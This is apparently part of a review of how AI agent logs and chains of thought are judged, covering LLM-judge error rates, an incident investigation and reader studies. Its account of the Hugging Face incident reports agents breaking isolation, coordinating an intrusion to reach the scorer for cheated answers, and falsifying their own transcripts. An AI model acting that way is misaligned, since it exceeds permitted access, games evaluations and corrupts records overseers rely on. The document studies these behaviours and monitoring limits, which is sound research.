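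Here the formula gives (0.059 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.90 = 0.01, or 1%, which is the right answer. But the result is very sensitive to the specificity she assumes. If she believed it was 96%, the same flags would give a rate of 2.1%, and if she believed it was 94.5%, they would give 0.4%. Measuring a specificity of 95% on 200 honest runs leaves a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, which is too large to tell these cases apart.

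The judge's errors also distort comparisons between versions of an agent. If the old version lies in 1% of runs and the new one in 2%, the judge will flag 5.9% of the old version's runs and 6.8% of the new version's. The share of runs flagged rises by only 15% even though the rate of lying has doubled.

The safest option is for a person to read all 590 flagged logs. A second judge with the same accuracy would cut the false alarms from 495 to about 25, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first judge's. Neither check would find the five lies the first judge missed. To estimate how many lies it misses, someone has to read a sample of the logs it didn't flag, and a random hundred would probably be too few to include any of the five.

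### What a judge misses when it sees only the outcome

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tests how much a judge misses by reading only the customer's request and the agent's final reply, which is quicker than reading the full run. The test uses a simulated support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script follows the desk's written procedure correctly to produce 100 clean runs. A program then makes one change to a correct run and replays it, so the type and position of the fault are known exactly. This produces 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault.

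Four of the types leave the reply unchanged. For example, the agent may refund the right amount without first checking whether the customer is eligible. The other two change the reply. In one, the agent stops early and sends a holding message, and in the other, it adds a promise that nothing in the run supports.

Mohammadi compared an outcome judge, which received only the request and the reply, with a step judge, which received the whole run and instructions to check each step. Both used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion weights. Besides counting flags, he calculated a paired difference, the share of faulty runs a judge flags minus the share of their clean originals it flags, which is zero for a judge that can't tell the two apart.

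| Runs | Outcome judge: flagged | Paired difference | Step judge: flagged | Paired difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 faults, reply unchanged | 55% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| 50 early stops | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| 50 invented promises | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |
| 100 clean runs | 33% | – | 0% | – |

The outcome judge flagged more than half of the runs with faults that never reached the reply, although it had nothing to detect those faults from. It tended to flag refunds, including 13 of 17 ordinary full-price refunds with nothing wrong in them. The program could insert some faults only into runs that ended in a refund, so without the clean originals, a developer would have thought the judge was especially good at detecting those faults.

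The step judge did much better, but it often failed to compare the reply with the record. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appears in the run. The judge approved all six steps and declared the run clean with 92% confidence. It caught one of the four invented promises, a voucher, every time, and the other three only once in 42 runs. In most of the missed cases, none of three attempts noticed the promise, so taking a majority vote didn't help and a second judge would add little.

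In a further test, Mohammadi showed the judge every step but asked only whether the reply was right. On faults that left the reply unchanged, the paired difference fell from +1.00 to +0.69, so the judge's results depend on its instructions as well as the evidence it sees. After an update to the program that runs the model, the outcome judge's flags on the same 100 clean runs also dropped from 33 to 23. Someone tracking an agent over several months could mistake the effect of such an update for a change in the agent.

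These results come from one small model on one artificial task, and the faults are tidier than real ones. When the same model acted as the agent in 60 runs, a rule-based checker found faults in 13. The step judge flagged only six of these, along with four runs the checker had passed. In the seven it missed, the agent had stopped after looking up the order and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution, a kind of fault the program never inserted. The step judge raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of runs were faulty, only 55% of its flags would be correct.

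### Reading the logs of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running on a set of security tasks broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research learned from the agents' logs during six days at OpenAI's offices.

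Their two main records were the agents' message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript contained the actions and the unedited chain of thought from one run, and many were millions of tokens long.

The investigators first had to check how complete the transcripts were. OpenAI initially gave them about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators picked random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that had written them, but most were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated coverage at roughly 30%. It then supplied a broader set, which included every transcript that matched a simple search for use of the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them and most of the others to a likely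 author. They estimate that the final records hold a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, it searched every transcript for one kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. It listed the relevant passages, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other copies of the model then read the highest-rated passages and some random ones, and wrote reports. The human investigators read selected passages. They also had the model match messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which showed how work spread through the group. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

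The sweeps had the problems described above. One sweep for agents that considered warning a human returned ten hits, of which only three to six were real. Another found that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with the records of their own runs. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were around 50%.

No one was looking for some of the most important findings at the start. While following up a sweep for deception, the investigators noticed that agents had falsified some tool calls in their transcripts. They designed a new sweep for this and found at least 96 altered transcripts, though the sweep missed some cases they already knew about. The changes they saw were small, obvious tests. METR can't rule out subtler ones, which would mean that part of the record is false.

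### How the investigators inferred motive

To find out why the agents attacked Hugging Face, the investigators had the model read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged every reason that each agent gave in its chain of thought:

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| solutions to the task, or records of other runs | 89 |
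| shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| resetting the target program | 25 |
| helping other agents | 21 |

Many agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They had found a way to produce the correct answer anyway, but believed that the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has completed its task, would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents' written reasoning revealed this mistaken belief, and their final actions would make little sense to someone who didn't know about it.

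METR concludes that the attack seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding the scorer rather than stealing answers. The tags barely support that ranking, since 97 and 89 are close. A second classification gives stronger evidence. The model chose one main motive for each agent, which was the scorer for about 60% and solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. But METR says the two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the classifications in detail. The agents that joined in the busiest hour may also have had different reasons from those that started the attack.

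The tag counts reflect what the agents wrote, which may differ from what caused their behavior. In the blackmail experiments of Macar and colleagues, models often wrote that they wanted to survive, but removing those statements hardly changed what they did. The investigators couldn't run a similar test here because they had no access to the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI told them it had deactivated the model after the incident.

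Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the logs adds another uncertainty, because it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted a harmful change with a harmless description, and the model's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that the model lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed if it had. Its finding that agents rarely thought about hiding from humans is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from an independent reader would be.

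### What the investigation left open

The logs didn't show why many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July. The agreed scope excluded whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. One OpenAI researcher said the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from one another. Testing that would require comparing models with and without such training. In an earlier proposal, described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR treated the search for causes in training as a separate task and acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

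The selection of transcripts also limits the conclusions. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis covers only those that used the message board. It can show that agents with impossible tasks were common on the board. The investigators would also have needed transcripts from agents that never joined the board to measure how much an impossible task increased the chance of joining.

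OpenAI published its own report, partly informed by METR's investigation, on the same day. METR had not seen that report beforehand and did not set out to confirm its claims. Both reports drew on records that OpenAI collected, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations. OpenAI's researchers also said that their ongoing search for severe deception had found nothing notable so far. This fits METR's finding, but a gap in the shared records would affect both. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's text, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions.

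### From many runs to one

Counting a behaviour across many logs can establish how common it is, if the sample is sound and someone has measured the judge's errors. It can also show that the behaviour and failure occur together, as poor state tracking and failure did in the rubric experiment of Chaduvula and colleagues, but neither result explains why an agent behaved as it did in a particular run.

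Suppose an airline has logs of 1,000 agent runs. The agent misread the fare rules in 200 of them, and 150 of those runs (75%) failed. Of the other 800 runs, 200 (25%) failed. Part of the difference in failure rates may come from complicated tickets, which could make fare rules harder to read and also cause other errors. The airline could compare runs with the same type of ticket, but it can only adjust for differences it has recorded.

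Even if the two groups were alike in every other way, the mistake wouldn't explain every failure that followed it. About 25% of the 200 runs, or 50, would have failed anyway. If misreading the rules never saves a run, about 100 of the 150 failures would not have happened without the mistake. A customer can't learn from these counts whether her failed run was one of those 100. A developer can try to find out by replaying that run with the mistake corrected.

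## Do these explanations help the people who read them?

A developer can test an explanation by replaying the run, but most people can only read it. Whether reading helps depends on the purpose, and studies measure four different outcomes:

- whether readers identify the steps that mattered, such as the misread fee in the invented airline run
- whether they can predict what the model will do next time, such as misquote the fee to another customer
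- whether they catch wrong answers, such as the €70 quote
- whether they trust the system more

These outcomes can conflict. If the agent's correct addition makes the airline's customer trust it more, she is more likely to pay €170.

### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentence in a chain of thought influenced a later one. They used chains that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for 15 school maths problems, all of which both models solved. They established the influences as follows:

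1. Choose a target sentence in the chain.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep the rest of the text before the target.
3. Let the model write the target again, always taking the most probable token so that chance plays no part.
4. Have an LLM judge rate the similarity of the old and new targets out of 10. A rating of 2 or less means that the deleted sentence was a cause, and 8 or more means that it wasn't.

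Eighty people with university degrees then answered 50 questions. Each question showed a chain up to the target, with four earlier sentences marked, exactly one of which was a cause, and showed how the target changed without the cause. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. On 25 questions, at least half of the participants chose the same sentence, but it was the right one on only 10 of them.

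In one chain, R1 works out that 16 glasses cost $64 and then writes "Wait, is that right?" Most participants thought this question depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price. It actually depended on the chain's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model went straight on to state the total. It's hard to see how anyone could have worked this out from the meaning of the sentences.

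The test is also narrow. In the example, the discounted price appears in two consecutive sentences, so deleting one leaves the other, and the test doesn't count the calculation as affecting the target. Because the most probable token is always chosen, a deletion that lowers a token's probability from 51% to 49% can change the target, while one that lowers it from 95% to 60% does not. Participants also did much better on R1's chains (38%) than on Qwen's (21%), so the overall figure depends heavily on the choice of models and questions.

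The task also tests prediction in a small way, since participants had to say which deletion would change the model's next sentence. But predicting how a model will handle a new case takes a different kind of understanding. For example, someone who has noticed that the airline agent confuses ticket types could expect it to misquote the next fee without knowing what prompted each "wait" in its reasoning. *ReTrace* (2025) asked readers broader questions, such as what the model's main strategy was and at which step it became confident of its answer.

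### Catching wrong answers

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people judging answers they can't easily check. They recruited high school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

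There were five groups of about 25 people. One group saw only the answers. The other four also saw R1's full chain of thought, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments for and against the answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
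| summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In the table of results from Palod and colleagues, people who saw the chain of thought accepted more of the right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly the same share of the wrong ones. This doesn't support the abstract's claim that chains of thought make people accept answers "regardless of their correctness". False trust, defined as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when people saw only the answer (47%, compared with 42% for the chain). The summary helped people both accept right answers and reject wrong ones, though less than the arguments for and against, which Palod and colleagues describe as the only explanation that did both.

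Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements, so the margin of error for the difference between two conditions is around 14 percentage points. The samples are therefore too small to rule out that the chain made people noticeably more likely to accept wrong answers. There is stronger evidence that people accept more wrong answers after a one-sided argument than after a two-sided one, because that difference was statistically significant. The group that saw two-sided arguments accepted 57% of all answers, the same as the group that saw no explanation, so the arguments didn't just make people suspicious.

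The summary condition imitates products from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which show users what appears to be a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original text. In the study, GPT-4o-mini condensed R1's chains to fewer than 250 words. People did slightly worse with the summaries than with the full chains, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The companies' own summaries may also work differently.

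The study also asked participants whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the one-sided arguments and 57% of the chains of thought. The one-sided arguments were the most popular explanations in the study, but they were plausible without being faithful, because a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after seeing only the problem and R1's answer. It had no information about how R1 reached that answer.

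People relied heavily on whether they found the chain helpful, accepting 87% of answers when they did and 36% when they didn't. The published percentages imply that R1 was right about 55% of the time in the first case and 44% in the second. A chain that people find unhelpful may therefore be a weak sign of a wrong answer, although the difference could be chance. If the sign is real, people gave it far too much weight.

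### Missing steps and confident wording

An answer can also be acceptable while the reasoning behind it is faulty. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed 800 people one chain of thought each, in which a model judged whether the behaviour in an illustrated scenario was morally acceptable. They left some chains intact and edited the others to introduce one type of error:

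| Chain | Readers who reported an error | Average trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| intact | 15.5% | 3.2 |
| missing step | 39.4% | 2.9 |
| contradiction | 69.0% | 2.3 |
| invented detail | 66.3% | 2.2 |

The low figure for missing steps matters because the hint tests described earlier showed that chains often leave out what influenced the answer. But the question's wording probably lowered the figure. Participants were asked whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, and someone who notices a missing step may not consider it an error of either kind.

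Trust was closely correlated with agreement with the verdict (0.82), but average trust also fell by about a point when the chain contained a contradiction or an invented detail. Park and colleagues' conclusion that people equate trust with agreement regardless of flaws in the reasoning is therefore too strong. They also found that people who agreed with the verdict reported fewer errors, and suggest that agreement makes people less critical. It is equally possible that people disagreed because they had found errors.

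The effect of wording is easier to interpret because the researchers assigned the wording at random. Compared with neutral wording, phrases such as "it is evident that" lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 40% but did not change their trust, so a survey of trust would not have detected the effect.

### When another model reads the chain

Human studies are slow, so some researchers use models as readers. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, tested whether one model's chain of thought leads other models to the same answer. They used five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights:

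1. One model writes a chain of thought for a problem.
2. Another program removes any explicit statement of the answer.
3. Each of the other models receives the chain in place of its own and gives an answer.
4. The researchers measure how often the models agree.

On 100 medical calculations, such as working out a risk score from a patient's notes, sharing a chain raised agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. On a second test, in which models had to infer an instruction from examples, agreement rose from 54% to 62%.

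Much of the agreement on the medical problems was on wrong answers. With a shared chain, the models' average accuracy never exceeded 40%, so at least 26 of the 66 percentage points of agreement were shared mistakes. A poor chain could also mislead a better model. One model with 32 billion weights got 41% of the problems right with its own reasoning, but only 25% with a chain from a weaker model.

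Pal and colleagues also asked 15 computer science and healthcare researchers to rate chains from four sources for clarity and ease of understanding. The chains that produced more agreement between models got higher ratings, and agreement predicted the ratings better than accuracy did, but four sources are too few to establish a general pattern. The participants judged how the chains read and didn't use them to reach a decision, because many lacked the specialist knowledge to do the calculations.

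Agreement between models isn't evidence that a chain of thought is faithful, because faithfulness depends on how the model that wrote it reached its answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a false description of how it added 36 and 59, but any competent model given that description would also arrive at 95.

A faithful explanation can also fail to produce agreement. The airline agent's note of a €20 fee may faithfully show why it quoted €70, but another model that can see the fare rules might correct the note and quote €170. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that models trained on similar data may share biases, and a chain that appeals to a shared bias will produce agreement for the wrong reason. Their test does measure whether a chain steers its readers, which is useful to know about any explanation.

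### Should people read the text as thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue against treating the text a model produces before its answer as a record of reasoning or thinking. They prefer the term "intermediate tokens" because words like "thinking" suggest that the text resembles the steps a person would take. In their view, these tokens help the model reach an answer, but any sense they make to a reader may be accidental. A model can produce a phrase like "aha" without having had a sudden insight, because such phrases are common in human writing about problems.

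Their main evidence comes from small models they trained to find paths through mazes. Each training example contained a maze, the steps a standard search algorithm took to solve it, and the final path. Because the algorithm follows exact rules, a program can check every step a trained model writes. Valid steps were only loosely associated with correct paths. Models trained on examples with steps from a different maze did as well or better. Accuracy dropped only when the training data mixed correct steps with steps from other mazes.

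These experiments show that a model can benefit from intermediate text with the wrong content, but not that every model ignores the content. When researchers changed a stated fact in Qwen3-4B's reasoning, as described earlier, the answer usually changed with it. The "aha" argument can also be tested, and Boppana and colleagues' probe results are some evidence that such phrases can reflect real uncertainty. Kambhampati and colleagues cite the false-trust study as showing that chains make people accept more wrong answers, but its figures don't show this.

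Defenders of chain-of-thought monitoring reply that a chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it doesn't record the model's thinking. Researchers can measure how useful suspicious sentences are by counting how often they appear in runs where the agent is known to have misbehaved. However, a chain with no suspicious sentences is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

The two positions are partly compatible. Kambhampati and colleagues are mainly concerned with users deciding whether to trust an answer, and they recommend checking the answer itself. That is good advice for the airline's customer, who could compare the quote with the fare rules. A monitor, however, may have to act before there is a result to check. But *Beyond Semantics* (2025), from the same research group, calls it unwise to rely on the tokens for monitoring in safety-critical settings without better evidence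 that they correspond to the model's computation.

The practical disagreement is about training. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that developers could train intermediate tokens for accuracy alone, even if the result no longer looks like language. Nothing would be lost if the text is worthless to readers, but if it is useful evidence, developers would lose one of the few ways to notice a problem early. That is why other researchers have publicly asked them to keep chains of thought readable enough to monitor.

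### Short answers and agent runs

The reader studies in this section all concern short answers to school maths problems, exam questions, moral questions and medical calculations. The evidence about people reading agent runs comes from the debugging interfaces described earlier, whose users were mostly developers.

The results for short answers may not carry over to agents. A run of several hundred steps gives readers more places to miss an error. But it also contains tool calls and their results, which a chain of thought for an exam question lacks. Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and results from their argument because these have a meaning outside the model. For example, the contents of the fare page and the €170 on the receipt don't depend on whether the agent's reasoning is faithful.

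An agent study modelled on Palod and colleagues' could use this difference. Before the booking, one group of customers would see only the €70 quote, another would also see the agent's reasoning, and a third would see the fare rule and the ticket type. The researchers would count how many people in each group accepted a wrong quote and how many rejected a right one.
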